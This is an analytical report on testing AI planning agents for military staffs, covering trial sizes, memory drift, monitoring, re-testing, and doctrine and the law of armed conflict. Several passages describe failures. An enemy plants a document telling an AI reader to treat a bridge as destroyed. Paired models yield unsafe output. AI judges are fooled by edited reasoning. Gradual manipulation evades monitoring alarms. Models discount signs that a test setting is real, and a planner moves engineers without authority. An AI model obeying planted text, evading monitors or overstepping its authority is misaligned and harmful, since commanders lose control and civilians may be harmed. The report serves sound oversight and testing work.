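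Suppose automated checks find 100 flawed drafts in 5,000, or 2%, and the staffs miss 10 of 50 planted errors, or 20%. Multiplying the two rates gives an estimated 0.4% of drafts that are flawed and get past the staffs. Allowing for uncertainty in the staffs' miss rate, the range is 0.2% to 0.7%, or wider if only a few staffs reviewed all 50 errors. Reaching a similar conclusion by testing whole teams would take hundreds of independent trials.

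The shortcut works only if the automated checks detect flawed drafts and the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. It also leaves out mistakes that people and software create together, such as when an officer moves the crossing to Friday but the fuel schedule stays on Thursday. The true failure rate could therefore be higher than the estimate, and the only way to find out by how much is to test the whole team.

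### Searching for failures

Random trials mostly cover cases that the team handles well, so adversarial testers deliberately look for cases it handles badly. The Department of Defense's February guidebook relays CDAO's suggestion that these testers give priority to extreme cases and to situations that were rare in the AI's training data. The department's September guidebook describes tools that vary the conditions in a simulation, search for points where the results change sharply, and indicate where real-world tests would be most useful.

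At the bridge, for example, the boat plan might work if the enemy reserve is six hours away and fail if it is two hours away. The search first tests four hours. If the plan works, the next test is at three hours, and each further test halves the remaining range. Four tests narrow the turning point to within 15 minutes, while testing every quarter of an hour would take 15 tests. The method assumes there is only one turning point. If the planner gives different answers to the same case, each test must be run many times.

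Human opponents can search for weaknesses more imaginatively. A team of officers could feed the planner false reports, copy its habits, or wait until the staff was busy with something else. To test a human-AI team, they should attack the way people and software work together, such as by making a flawed recommendation look exactly like one the staff approved the day before.

These searches find more failures per test, but they do not show how common the failures are. Twelve failures in 100 hostile trials do not imply a 12% failure rate in the field, because the testers picked the trials for their difficulty. A search that finds no failures may have tested the wrong situations. An army still needs some randomly chosen trials to estimate the failure rate.

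### Testing narrower claims

The amount of testing needed also depends on what an army wants to claim. No feasible test could support the claim "This team plans well", because it covers every mission, crew and enemy. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented test practices and found no support for broad claims about how agentic systems behave, but they think narrower claims are achievable if the methods mature. These could be about a defined type of mission, the steps an agent takes, rules that software enforces while the agent runs, or how much the agent's answers vary.

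For the battalion, a narrow claim might be that trained staffs can use the current release to plan river crossings for up to four companies. This fixes the mission, the training and the model version, which reduces the 600 combinations to five, one for each kind of enemy behaviour. At a correlation of 0.3, the army would still need about 10,000 runs in total to support "under 1%" for each of the five separately, or 2,000 to support it for all five mixed in realistic proportions.

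Some claims can be tested with almost no crews. If an ordinary program blocks every order that would send a vehicle over a weak bridge, testers can check that program instead of the language model that wrote the order. They would also need to check that nobody can bypass the program and that its bridge data are correct. This is the most practical way to support claims such as "under 0.1%", but it works only for rules that someone can write down.

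Testing a claim about average benefit also takes fewer trials than testing a claim about rare disasters. In the civilian experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed in 2024, people with AI outscored people alone by 0.64 of a standard deviation on average. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gain that large, an army would need about 40 staffs with the software and 40 without, each planning once. Finding such a gain could justify using the software to improve ordinary plans, but it would not show that the software never causes a catastrophe.

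An assurance case can set out each of these claims, the evidence for it, and why the evidence should apply in the field. CDAO also suggests using one to identify possible failures, so that testers know where to look. The narrower the claims, the more often a real mission will fall outside them. A staff permitted to use the planner for four companies needs to know what to do when a fifth arrives, and the software should warn the staff that the tests no longer apply.

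## Do test results still hold once the system is in use?

A staff can easily see that a fifth company has arrived and that the mission no longer matches the tests. Many other changes are harder to notice. After fielding, an AI agent may read sources that weren't in the tests, gain new tools and build up memories, while the people using it change. Its test results can therefore go out of date even if nobody has altered the software.

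### The argument that connects a test to the field

In an assurance case for the battalion's planning software, the claim might be that fewer than one river-crossing plan in ten will fail. The evidence might be 30 independent trials without a failure. The case also needs an argument that the staffs, rivers and enemies in those trials were enough like the real ones for the result to carry over. The National Academies noted in 2023 that one could define testing as the activity that produces the evidence for such arguments.

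Richard and colleagues conclude that the weak part of testing AI agents is the argument that the results will hold in use. Even if testers follow every procedure and report their results accurately, those results may be a poor guide to how the agent behaves in a real headquarters.

To reach this conclusion, they screened 26 public documents on testing AI and autonomous systems, mainly from the United States, Britain and NATO, and extracted 240 testing practices. They identified the assumptions each practice makes about the system under test, then considered whether those assumptions would hold for an agent. They also interviewed about a dozen specialists found through personal contacts. They acknowledge that classified programmes may already have filled some of the gaps. Their review is therefore better evidence of what armed forces have published than of how they test. Because the review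 included no tests of its own, its account of how agents undermine the methods is mostly reasoning.

They found eight assumptions, in four groups:

| Group | What testers usually assume | Why an agent may not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | They can sort the system's possible behaviour into classes and try a sample of each | It makes up its own sequences of steps |
| Specifiability | They know what information it will receive | It chooses many of its own sources |
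| Specifiability | The systems it connects to stay the same | It can gain tools and subagents |
| Stability | Repeated trials measure one unchanging process | Each step affects the next, and memory carries over |
| Stability | Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Its memory changes without any declaration |
| Stability | Its objective stays fixed | It reorders priorities as the situation develops |
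| Composability | Tests of the parts are a guide to the whole | Agents work from each other's output |
| Supervisability | A person has the understanding, authority and time to intervene | It works fast, delegates out of sight and keeps changing |

An agent might satisfy most of these assumptions on the day of the test and break several of them a month later.

### New sources and new tools

During trials, the corps' planner may have used five databases of clean test data. In the field, it may also find slides from an allied headquarters that still show a road that washed out last spring. The trials provide no evidence of how it would handle them.

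Retrieved text can also act as an instruction. An enemy could plant a document with a sentence instructing any AI system that reads it to treat the northern bridge as destroyed. Richard and colleagues point out that checking the format of incoming data does not prevent this, because a malicious document can be correctly formatted.

The paper's example of a system that grows after approval is a coalition network. An ally connects its own AI system, which comes with different rules of engagement, secrecy rules and chains of approval. The connection is routine for the engineers, but it immediately makes the approved list of connected systems out of date and makes it less clear which country is answerable for which recommendation.

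Testing only the new member would not be enough. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt in which attackers got unsafe output from a pair of models 43% of the time, although each model alone complied with less than 3% of such attacks. The experiment shows that two models that seem safe separately can be unsafe together, though it did not involve military planning. The review therefore supports reopening the assurance case for the whole system whenever its members change.

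### What happens when an agent remembers

Suppose a naval task group uses an AI agent to maintain a shared map of nearby ships. At two in the morning, a radar detects a vessel heading east and then loses it. At four, a drone photographs a vessel 30 nautical miles further east, and the agent infers that it is the same one. The officer who takes over at six sees a single ship with a continuous track, although the link between the two sightings is the agent's guess. Because the map shows only one ship, the agent does not check a submarine's sonar for a second ship.

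Richard and colleagues describe a handover of this kind, in which an officer inherits a mix of the system's observations and inferences and can't tell them apart. The picture is up to date and everyone shares it, but the officer can't judge how far to trust it.

The agent's behavior now depends partly on a memory that did not exist when testers examined it. Configuration records, which track software versions and settings, would show no change since the system's approval, so nothing would prompt a new test. Erasing the memory at every handover would restore the system that the testers approved, but the agent could then no longer pass a current picture from one watch to the next, which is its purpose.

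The Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook describes a similar problem in machines that alter their own algorithms during use, and calls their test results only a "snapshot". Its example is a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces. The change may be barely noticeable until the vehicle has to cross brown ground. An agent's memory can change its behavior in a comparable way while the underlying model stays the same.

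Experiments with civilian agents support this point. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice when new information invalidates an old memory without directly contradicting it. For example, a user mentions cycling to work every day and, months later, a broken leg. The model then has to suggest a commuting plan for the week. The best model got 55.2% of 1,200 questions right, across 400 such scenarios. A military planning agent would face the same difficulty if it had a note that the battalion had 12 boats and then read that the engineers' depot had burned down.

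An agent may retrieve the right memory and still not use it. In 55 hard cases in *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the text retrieved from memory included the correct, latest value, but the agent acted on that value in only 30.

Irrelevant memories can also change what an agent does. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave eight models professional tasks along with memories of the user's private life. One user liked to skim novels, which should not affect how thoroughly an agent checks a product catalogue. Memories like this shifted 38% to 83% of the critical settings towards worse values, depending on the model, compared with 5% to 12% for neutral memories.

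The researchers had refined these scenarios to produce as much drift as possible, so the figures are worst cases. When they swapped in memories written for other scenarios, the effect shrank but persisted in both models they tried. By analogy, a note that a commander dislikes long briefings might lead a planner to run fewer checks. Nobody seems to have tested this with a military system.

### The people change too

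Apparently no one has published measurements of how staff turnover or workarounds affect a human-AI team after fielding, so the effects have to be inferred. If officers spend two years in a post and leave at a steady rate, a quarter of the tested staff will have gone after six months and half after a year. Their replacements may have learned the software from a colleague in an afternoon instead of taking the course the tested staff took.

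The staff's growing trust in the system could matter more. In the staged-testing example, the staff missed 20% of flawed drafts, so an estimated 0.4% of all drafts were flawed and went undetected. If months of good advice led the staff to miss 60% of flawed drafts, that share would triple to 1.2%, even though the software had not changed.

Workarounds can remove a safeguard that the test results depended on. For example, staffs in a test might sketch their own courses of action before opening the AI planner's draft. Once the system is in use, a busy staff may open the draft first and fill in the sketches afterwards, and the paperwork would still look complete.

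Officers may also keep having the conversations in which they notice clashing dates during a two-week trial, out of habit, but have fewer of them over the following year. Richard and colleagues note that an agent can change who decides, who talks to whom and who knows what, often without anyone choosing to reorganise the staff. They regard human supervision as the largest gap in the research. One of their suggestions is to record when officers reject a recommendation and why, which could help show whether approval has become routine.

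### Why simulation may not predict real behaviour

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, developed a dogfighting program that easily beat a human pilot in simulation. DARPA then put the program in a real aircraft, where experienced test pilots could switch it off. They often did so as soon as it tried the new manoeuvres that had excited its developers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*. The account comes from Josh Wallin, who wrote *Safe and Effective* (2025), a report on military AI testing from the think tank CNAS.

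Part of the gap between simulation and reality therefore arose because people behaved differently in the aircraft. Planning staffs might also behave differently in a real war. Officers may accept an unusual plan in an exercise, where nobody will die, but reject it in a war. In that case, the exercise would overstate the benefit of software whose main strength is proposing unusual plans.

AI models may also behave differently in real use than in tests. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of incidents in which its models, during security tests, had discounted signs that their surroundings were real. The company had not anticipated this in its pre-release testing, and it said that building evaluations that represent a model's behaviour in use is an open research problem.

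### Which claims survive fielding?

Richard and colleagues think narrower claims are achievable about bounded missions, enforced rules, whole trajectories and variation between runs. Some of these claims should hold better than others when the agent and its users change.

Rules that ordinary software enforces should hold up best, because the checking program does not depend on what the agent remembers. Engineers can prove in advance that the rules have certain properties, so the program only has to make a quick comparison when the agent requests an order. A program could enforce "Nobody may remove the unit protecting the main attack without the commander's approval," but "Follow the commander's intent" is too vague to check.

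A claim about a bounded mission holds only while the mission stays within its bounds. The headquarters can easily count companies, but it also needs a way to notice when the area or the sources of information no longer match those in the tests, and another planning method to use when that happens.

Judging the whole trajectory is useful after fielding because every run can leave a log. Reviewers can use these logs to keep checking, for example, whether the agent read the latest weather report before it chose a date.

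People would soon have too many logs to read, so a second AI model could review them. Richard and colleagues cite several reasons for caution. In one comparison, no AI model used as a judge did well on every kind of task. Another study found that rewording the instructions without changing their meaning changed the judges' verdicts. In a third, researchers increased the judges' false-positive rates by up to 90% by altering only an agent's written reasoning, not its actions. AI judges are therefore better suited to picking out runs for people to examine than to certifying a system.

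Measuring how much a planner's recommendations vary gives testers a baseline for judging later results. Suppose the approved planner recommended the northern crossing in 60% of a very large number of runs on one test problem. If nothing has changed, it will nearly always recommend that crossing in 23 to 37 of 50 new runs on the same problem. A result of 25 would be unremarkable, but 15 would be strong evidence that the planner's behaviour had changed.

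### Monitoring, diagnosis and correction

According to the Department of Defense's guidebook, future autonomous systems will likely need testing after acceptance, partly because many of the worst failures are very rare. The same reasoning applies to planning software.

Waiting for bad plans to accumulate is too slow for most headquarters. An army would have to examine more than 400 plans to have an 80% chance of detecting that the share of flawed plans had doubled from 2% to 4%. At one plan a week, that would take about eight years. A targeting system that makes 1,000 recommendations a day would produce enough cases in less than a day, but someone would still have to identify the flawed ones.

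A faster method is to keep a frozen copy of the approved system, with the memory it had at approval, and give it some of the problems the live system receives. Large differences between their answers would show that the live system no longer behaves like the version that testers examined.

The move may be an improvement, however. The live planner may avoid boats because its memory contains a note that the commander rejected them on Tuesday, which the frozen copy lacks. To find the cause, engineers can remove one memory at a time and run the problem again. Dabas and colleagues made a similar comparison by running their models with and without memories. If the planner uses boats again after Tuesday's note is removed, the note was probably responsible, and an officer can decide whether it still applies.

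An automatic alarm can miss slow changes if its baseline keeps updating. Suppose it compares each month's score with the previous month's and sounds when the score drops by five points. A planner that lost two points every month would never set it off, even after losing 24 points in a year. Richard and colleagues therefore recommend pairing such an alarm with a fixed baseline.

Correcting a false memory is harder than finding it. If the drone's photograph turns out to show a fishing boat, the agent may already have used its mistaken conclusion about the ship in a summary, a subagent's notes and the next day's patrol plan. Restoring the previous day's copy of the memory would remove the error, but also everything true the agent had learned since.

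An agent that manages its own memory can also delete facts that new information has not affected. This happened in one test in *StaleBench* (2026), where a model decided which stored facts to keep, rewrite or delete. Later searches found no version of about 13% of the facts.

*PACMI* (2026) proposes recording where each memory came from. A system could then re-examine every conclusion that depended on the photograph and keep the outdated entry as a historical record. This would help with the summary and the notes, but it could not call back a patrol that had already sailed.

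### When should test evidence expire?

Airlines inspect aircraft at set intervals and also after events such as a hard landing. Evidence about a human-AI team could likewise have both an expiry date and a list of events that trigger new tests. The expiry date would catch gradual changes that nobody noticed, and the triggers would deal with changes that should not wait. A re-testing plan might look like this:

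| Change since testing | Do software records show it? | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| New model or release | Usually | Rerun the automated tests, then test again with a few staffs |
| New tool or allied system | Usually | Test the whole connected system |
| New memories | Not as a version change | Compare the live system with the frozen copy |
| New officers or habits | No | Plant errors and measure how many the staff catches |
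| New enemy tactics | No | Have a fresh team of officers attack the system |

Richard and colleagues argue that the decision to field an agent should be reviewed for as long as the agent is in use, with a named owner for the risks that testing could not resolve. Someone would need the authority to withdraw the system when the test evidence for it expired, even in the middle of a campaign. But they say that nobody has yet established how large a change in behaviour should trigger a new test or a withdrawal. Any expiry date chosen now would therefore rest on judgement.

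Testing also has to keep up with the software. John Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's first joint AI centre, said in 2025 that updates may arrive in "hours and days, not months and years", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. If a full trial takes two weeks and the software changes every week, the results will always be for an older version. Shanahan suggested training people to test AI within their own units during a war, instead of always sending it back to a central facility.

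Another option is to approve a limited range of future changes in advance, as regulators can do for medical devices, so that the maker does not need a new approval for each one. For planning software, an army might pre-approve updated maps but require new trials for a different model. This would mean fewer re-tests, but it would not cover changes in the agent's memory or the staff's habits.

### An enemy who adapts

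Developers of automated cars cannot test every situation either. They define the conditions in which a car may drive itself, such as road type, speed and weather, and then test a sample of situations within those limits. Richard and colleagues think armed forces could adapt this method, but point out that the conditions of military operations are harder to list and that an enemy will try to make the system fail.

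A failure rate measured in testing can be far too low if an enemy can create the conditions that make the system fail. Suppose the planner fails only when a false fuel report arrives within an hour of its deadline, which happens in 1% of randomly chosen test problems. A car that drives badly in fog does not encounter more fog as a result, but an enemy that discovers the planner's weakness can send a false report before every deadline. The planner could then fail much more often than 1% of the time.

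The comparison with aviation has a similar limit. When investigators find the cause of a crash, airlines can fix the same fault in other aircraft, so that kind of crash should become rarer. If an army fixes one weakness in its planner, the enemy has a reason to look for another. The enemy might also learn how the monitoring works and influence the planner too gradually to set off an alarm.

Testers can play the enemy, but the Department of Defense's guidebook warns that their assumptions about how an adversary behaves may not match real threats. Tests based on last year's tactics may therefore need replacing even if the software and staff haven't changed.

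An army at war therefore faces a difficult choice about whether to update its planner. Updating it weakens the evidence from earlier tests, but Shanahan warned that AI without regular updates will go stale and that the adversary will corrupt it. A separate checking program would make the choice easier, because the army could keep that program unchanged when only the model changed. But finding out whether officers still catch the new model's mistakes would take time, because they would first have to work with it.

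## What do doctrine and law require of the people in the team?

A commander who approves an AI-drafted plan is responsible for it, even if nobody yet knows how well the staff catches the software's mistakes. Military doctrine and the law of armed conflict both assign duties to people, and neither lets a commander delegate them to software. They are much less clear about how much thought an approval must involve.

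### Why the commander answers for the plan

*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) recounts a long firefight in Afghanistan in 2009, in which Ray Ramos led an American Ranger platoon. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to the same enemy, so he authorised his men to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his, although other people had supplied the information he acted on.

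Armies treat plans the same way. US Army policy holds commanders responsible for everything their units do or fail to do. The battalion commander at the bridge can let the intelligence officer estimate where the enemy reserve is, but still answers for a plan based on a bad estimate, whether the estimate came from an officer or an AI agent. The rule places responsibility on the only person with authority over every part of the plan, and gives that person a reason to ask how the staff produced it.

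In criminal law, "command responsibility" has a narrower meaning. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, commanders can be guilty of crimes committed by their forces if they knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Britain is a party to the treaty, but the United States is not. The rule applies only if a subordinate committed a crime. If a planner lists a school as a barracks and every officer honestly believes it, there may be no crime by a subordinate, although the commander may still have broken a separate duty to check.

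Legal scholars call this a responsibility gap. Test results could narrow it, because a commander who has read that the staff catches only 40% of flawed targets will struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen a mistake.

### Can software act on the commander's intent?

Under doctrine based on commander's intent, subordinates are expected to depart from orders that no longer make sense. If the boat landing upstream fails, a company commander who knows that the aim is to take the bridge intact may attack through the village without waiting for permission. The US Army calls this disciplined initiative. It works because the company commander and the superior officer have the same training, and because the company commander has explained the plan back to the superior and will answer for the choice.

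The corps' planner did something similar when it moved the bridging engineers from the northern crossing to the southern one, but nobody had given it that authority. Asking it to explain the intent would also be a weaker check than asking an officer, because a language model can restate the intent correctly and then make choices that don't follow from it.

A commander could address this by deciding in advance which changes the planner may make alone. For example, it might be allowed to reschedule fuel convoys but need approval to change the crossing site. Staffs already identify decisions that only the commander may take, so this would extend an existing practice. Testers could then send the planner reports that favour a change requiring approval and count how often it asks for approval before making the change.

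Such limits will matter more if software takes on more of the work. In April 2026, the Pentagon approved a revised targeting doctrine that allows greater use of AI in designating targets, according to *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), which summarizes Bloomberg's reporting on internal documents.

### What does Directive 3000.09 cover?

The best-known American rule on human judgement is in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. Deputy Secretary Ashton Carter issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), and the Pentagon replaced it in 2023. The directive requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to ensure that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to a Department of Defense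 summary, the weapons must also have performed well under realistic conditions.

The word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. The United States told other governments in 2018 that the appropriate level of human judgement varies between weapons, settings and even functions of the same weapon. It also distinguished judgement from manual control. On this view, an officer can exercise judgement by deciding when and where to switch on a missile defence system, without approving each shot.

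Most planning software falls outside the directive, which excludes "systems that are not weapon systems". Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, told reporters that autonomous weapons are "certainly not synonymous with artificial intelligence" (Breaking Defense, 2023). The Pentagon's more general ethical principles cover other AI systems. Maven is a harder case because it can send fire orders to the guns. But it sends them only after a person approves, so it does not meet the directive's test for an autonomous weapon, which is whether the system selects and engages targets by itself.

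In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that the directive's test is about what a system does, so it should apply to targeting software as well as to drones and missiles. Their proposed definition covers any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Planning software that waits for an officer's click would still fall outside it, even if the officer clicked within two seconds. But they also write that the directive should cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill. This version would be much broader and might include software that only schedules ammunition deliveries.

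The directive's idea of failure also suits weapons better than plans. The 2012 version, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, defines an "unintended engagement" as damage to people or objects that the operators did not intend to target, including excessive collateral damage. If the UN mission is right that the school at Minab was the intended point of impact, the missile went where its operators sent it, and the mistake was in choosing the target.

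In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by early December, so the 2023 text presumably still applies. The Pentagon must notify Congress of any change within 30 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.

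The memorandum applies to planning software as well as weapons. It requires national security AI to be controllable, meaning that people can "monitor the operation and outcomes of a system and take corrective action". Testers could check this by making the planning software drift from its instructions and measuring how long the staff takes to notice and correct it. A page by Nguyen and Horowitz describes the memorandum as placing accountability for AI in the chain of command instead of with outside regulators. But the memorandum's clause on commanders is narrower and concerns free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and civil liberties, not the quality of military plans.

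### What would Congress add?

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would extend the directive's phrase to planning. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the draft would bar the military from planning attacks with AI without the "incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", but that it does not describe what such judgement looks like.

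The draft is more specific about the machines. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that they would have to let people supervise them, intervene and take manual control, and would have to record how they selected targets. Testers could check each of these features, but even if a system had all of them, an officer could still approve everything without reading it.

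On 8 December 2026, the committee's leaders released a version of the bill negotiated with the House. The announcement from the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) does not list the bill's provisions, and the bill has no legal force until both chambers pass it and the president signs it.

### Britain, NATO and China

Britain's rules apply directly to planning tools. JSP 936, which the Ministry of Defence issued in November 2024, covers AI throughout British defence, from weapons to office software. It turns five ethical principles from 2022 into duties and requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers for responsible AI. The wording on responsibility in the table below comes from those principles.

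In 2021, NATO adopted six principles of responsible use that apply to AI of every kind, although member states do much of the work of carrying them out. One principle requires that people be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

Much less is public about China. In a position paper submitted to a UN weapons conference in 2021, China called for human control of relevant weapon systems, with people able to suspend them at any time. This was a diplomatic statement, not an instruction to Chinese staffs. China's armed forces make major decisions through Communist Party committees, in which a political commissar shares authority with the commander. So even if Chinese doctrine requires a person to approve an AI-drafted plan, it may be harder to say which person is accountable for it.

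| Policy | Operative words | Does it cover planning software? | What a tester could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Generally not | Whether operators can predict what the weapon will do and stop it in time |
| UK JSP 936 | "clearly defined means by which human control is exercised throughout their lifecycles" | Yes | Whether each stage has a named person and a control that still works when the staff is busy |
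| NATO principles | "clear human responsibility shall apply in order to ensure accountability" | Yes | Whether an outsider can trace each part of an approved plan to the person who accepted it |
| China's 2021 position paper | "under human control" | Apparently not | Whether a person can suspend the weapon at any moment |

None of these documents sets a minimum review time or catch rate. A tester can measure both, but someone else has to decide what result is good enough.

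The differences between policies also cause trouble when allies plan together. The Cove, an Australian Army site for professional education, compares three policy formulations among Australia's coalition partners and finds that all three rest on the same body of law. A shared planner could therefore satisfy one ally's policy and not another's, although both must obey the same rules on whom they may attack. The Cove also offers draft procedures for units to use until formal doctrine catches up.

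### What the law of armed conflict asks of planners

The most detailed rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Britain and China are parties. The United States is not, but it accepts many of the same duties as binding customary law, which comes from the consistent practice of states. Article 57 applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", so its duties can fall on staff officers who draft a COA as well as on the commander who approves it.

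Planners must first do "everything feasible" to verify that a target is military. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones, so an extra hour of checking may be feasible before a planned campaign but not during an ambush. If there is doubt about whether a normally civilian building, such as a school, is in military use, the treaty requires attackers to presume that it is not. A database that records only "military" or "civilian" cannot record that doubt, so an AI planner that uses it may never show the staff that the presumption applies.

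They must also take feasible precautions when choosing how to attack. The battalion might shell the road at night, when fewer civilians use it, or choose a smaller weapon. A planner that optimises only for speed and ammunition won't propose such options unless someone adds civilian harm to the factors it counts.

The third duty is proportionality, which means planners must not launch an attack if they expect civilian harm that would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Software can estimate how many people are in a building, but the advantage of destroying it depends on the rest of the plan. Suppose an officer judges on Tuesday that striking a radar near a village is proportionate because the strike protects the northern crossing. On Wednesday, the planner moves the crossing south. Destroying the radar now offers much less advantage, but the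 strike may stay in the plan with Tuesday's approval. The law requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes clear that the harm would be excessive. A staff therefore needs to know which approvals depended on the assumption that has changed.

Courts judge these decisions by the information available at the time, not by hindsight. In 2003, the UN tribunal that tried Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, asked what a reasonably well-informed person would have expected when making reasonable use of that information. This standard could help a commander whose software gave a convincing wrong answer, but it would help less if the software had displayed a warning that nobody opened.

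The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes this body of law, accepts AI decision support but wants it to help people make legal judgements, not make those judgements for them. It is partly concerned that a person may adopt the software's answer without examining it. Planning software can identify a building as a probable barracks, but in the ICRC's view an officer has to decide whether the law permits an attack on it.

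### Could AI improve compliance?

The White House memorandum says that AI can help the military operate precisely and minimise harm to civilians. The ICRC has acknowledged that faster and wider analysis of information could help people comply with the law. Ramos, who opposes handing lethal decisions to machines, thinks that software that combined sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome in 2009.

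This argument has a good legal basis because the duty to verify depends on what is feasible. A small staff can't compare ten years of satellite images for every target, but software might. Once an army has a tool that can spot a new playground beside an old barracks, a commander who doesn't use it may struggle to claim that the staff did everything feasible. Better software could therefore raise the legal standard as well as help people meet it.

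However, the same software can increase the number of attacks. If a staff approves 1,000 targets and 2% are wrongly identified, it makes 20 mistakes. If software halves the error rate but lets the staff approve 5,000 targets, the staff makes 50 mistakes. More civilians may die even though each decision is more reliable. The law judges attacks one at a time and sets no limit on the total, so both sides of this argument can be right. An army could use the time that software saves to check the same number of targets more thoroughly, but Article 57 does not oblige it to limit the number it approves.

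### Which international commitments are binding?

Additional Protocol I binds the states that joined it, and customary law binds the rest. The newer agreements on military AI are political promises, which no court can enforce.

In December 2024, the UN General Assembly voted 159 to 2 to adopt its first resolution on military AI in general. The resolution affirmed that international law applies to military AI at every stage from design to use. Such resolutions show what governments are willing to support, but they don't oblige states to change how they plan.

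The REAIM summits on responsible military AI have lost support. About 60 states, including the United States and China, backed a call to action in The Hague in 2023. A similar number endorsed a more detailed document in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and neither the United States nor China did.

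The 2023 US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is the most useful of these texts for planning staffs. The more than 50 states that endorsed it agreed that people who use or approve military AI should have enough training to understand its limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. An army could test whether the training works by planting errors in the AI's output and seeing whether staff catch them, but the declaration provides for no inspections or penalties.

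The wording of commitments to human control over nuclear weapons matters a great deal to planners. The United States, Britain and France said in 2022 that they would keep human control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. "Informing" could cover a decision-support system that tells a president whether an attack is under way. In a joint statement in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed human control only over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A leader could keep that commitment while relying on an AI system's warning and its ranked list of responses.

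Neither statement is a treaty. In 2025, the General Assembly passed a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, but the United States and Russia voted against it. A binding rule may come sooner from national law. The Senate committee's draft would ban using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, although the Arms Control Association notes that the draft omits a separate proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting. Under the draft, software could still help write the plan that a president chooses from.

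### What does meaningful human judgement need?

Senator Mark Kelly, who promoted some of the Senate language, wants to guarantee "ultimate human responsibility" for lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). This would make a person answerable for the use of force. Other proposals concern what that person needs in order to be fairly held responsible.

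In 2018 guidelines for a campaign group of robotics experts, the computer scientist Noel Sharkey argued that a commander must take an active part in thinking about an attack, with enough time to consider the target, its importance and the likely harm. An army can use the planted-error tests to measure whether its reviewers have enough time, but the amount they need will differ between a bridge and a crowded city block.

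Heather Roff and Richard Moyes argued in 2016 that the person also needs accurate information about the goal, the technology and the setting. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre had made a related proposal in 2015. They wanted people to make informed, conscious decisions, with enough information to judge whether an attack is lawful. They also wanted the weapon to be properly tested and its operators trained. By that standard, an officer who approves a plan from an untested system lacks meaningful control, no matter how long they spend reading the plan.

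Boardman and Butcher's 2019 conditions include freedom of choice and the ability to change what the system does, so they come closest to requiring that people have the authority to refuse. When Britain joined Additional Protocol I, it stated that the duty to cancel an attack falls only on people with the authority and practical ability to do so. An analyst who can see that a target is a school but can't stop the strike may therefore have no such duty. Testers could plant a flawed recommendation that a senior officer appears to have endorsed and see whether a junior officer rejects it.

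Ramos doubts that any arrangement can replace a person who infers intent from context, at least in close combat on the ground. Bondar and Mande, by contrast, argue that people can't keep up with the volume of data or the pace of decisions in future wars. They want people to supervise systems that evaluators have examined in advance, rather than approve each action.

The two sides disagree about whether judgements made in advance can cover later decisions. Some can, such as a commander's decision on Monday that no strike may land within 500 metres of a hospital, which software can enforce all week. But the commander can't know on Monday whether a strike on Thursday will be proportionate, because its military value depends on a plan that may change on Wednesday.

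## Who checks the testing, and can they keep up?

Relying on software tested in advance works only if there are enough evaluators with the time to do the work and the independence to report bad results. In the United States, the main independent test office lost about half its staff in 2025. Less than eight months later, the Pentagon told its organisations to adopt new AI models within 30 days of release.

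### Who can stop a system?

Several bodies share the work of testing and oversight, and most of them can only advise:

| Body | What it does | Can it stop a system? |
|---|---|---|
| Programme office | Buys the system and arranges tests during development | It can delay a release, but it has a schedule to keep |
| Test organisations of the armed services | Run trials with typical users | No |
| Director of Operational Test and Evaluation | Approves test plans for major programmes and reports results to the defence secretary and Congress | Not directly |
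| CDAO, the AI office | Writes AI policy and supplies guidance and tools | Seldom, because the services carry out the policy |
| Senior acquisition officials and commanders | Decide whether to field the system | Yes |
| Inspector general and Government Accountability Office | Audit the others and recommend changes | No |
| Congress | Passes laws and budgets | Yes |

The operational test office gets most of its influence from a law that keeps major programmes in small-scale production until operational testing is complete. This works for missiles, which have to be built in a factory. But once planning software runs on a classified network, thousands more officers can get access to it without any further production, so the law does much less to limit its spread.

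### Fewer testers and a lower rank for the AI office

Congress created the operational test office in 1983 so that someone outside the programme offices would judge their products. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 to 46 and end its contractor support. He wrote that an internal review had found redundant work that the law did not require, and he expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year.

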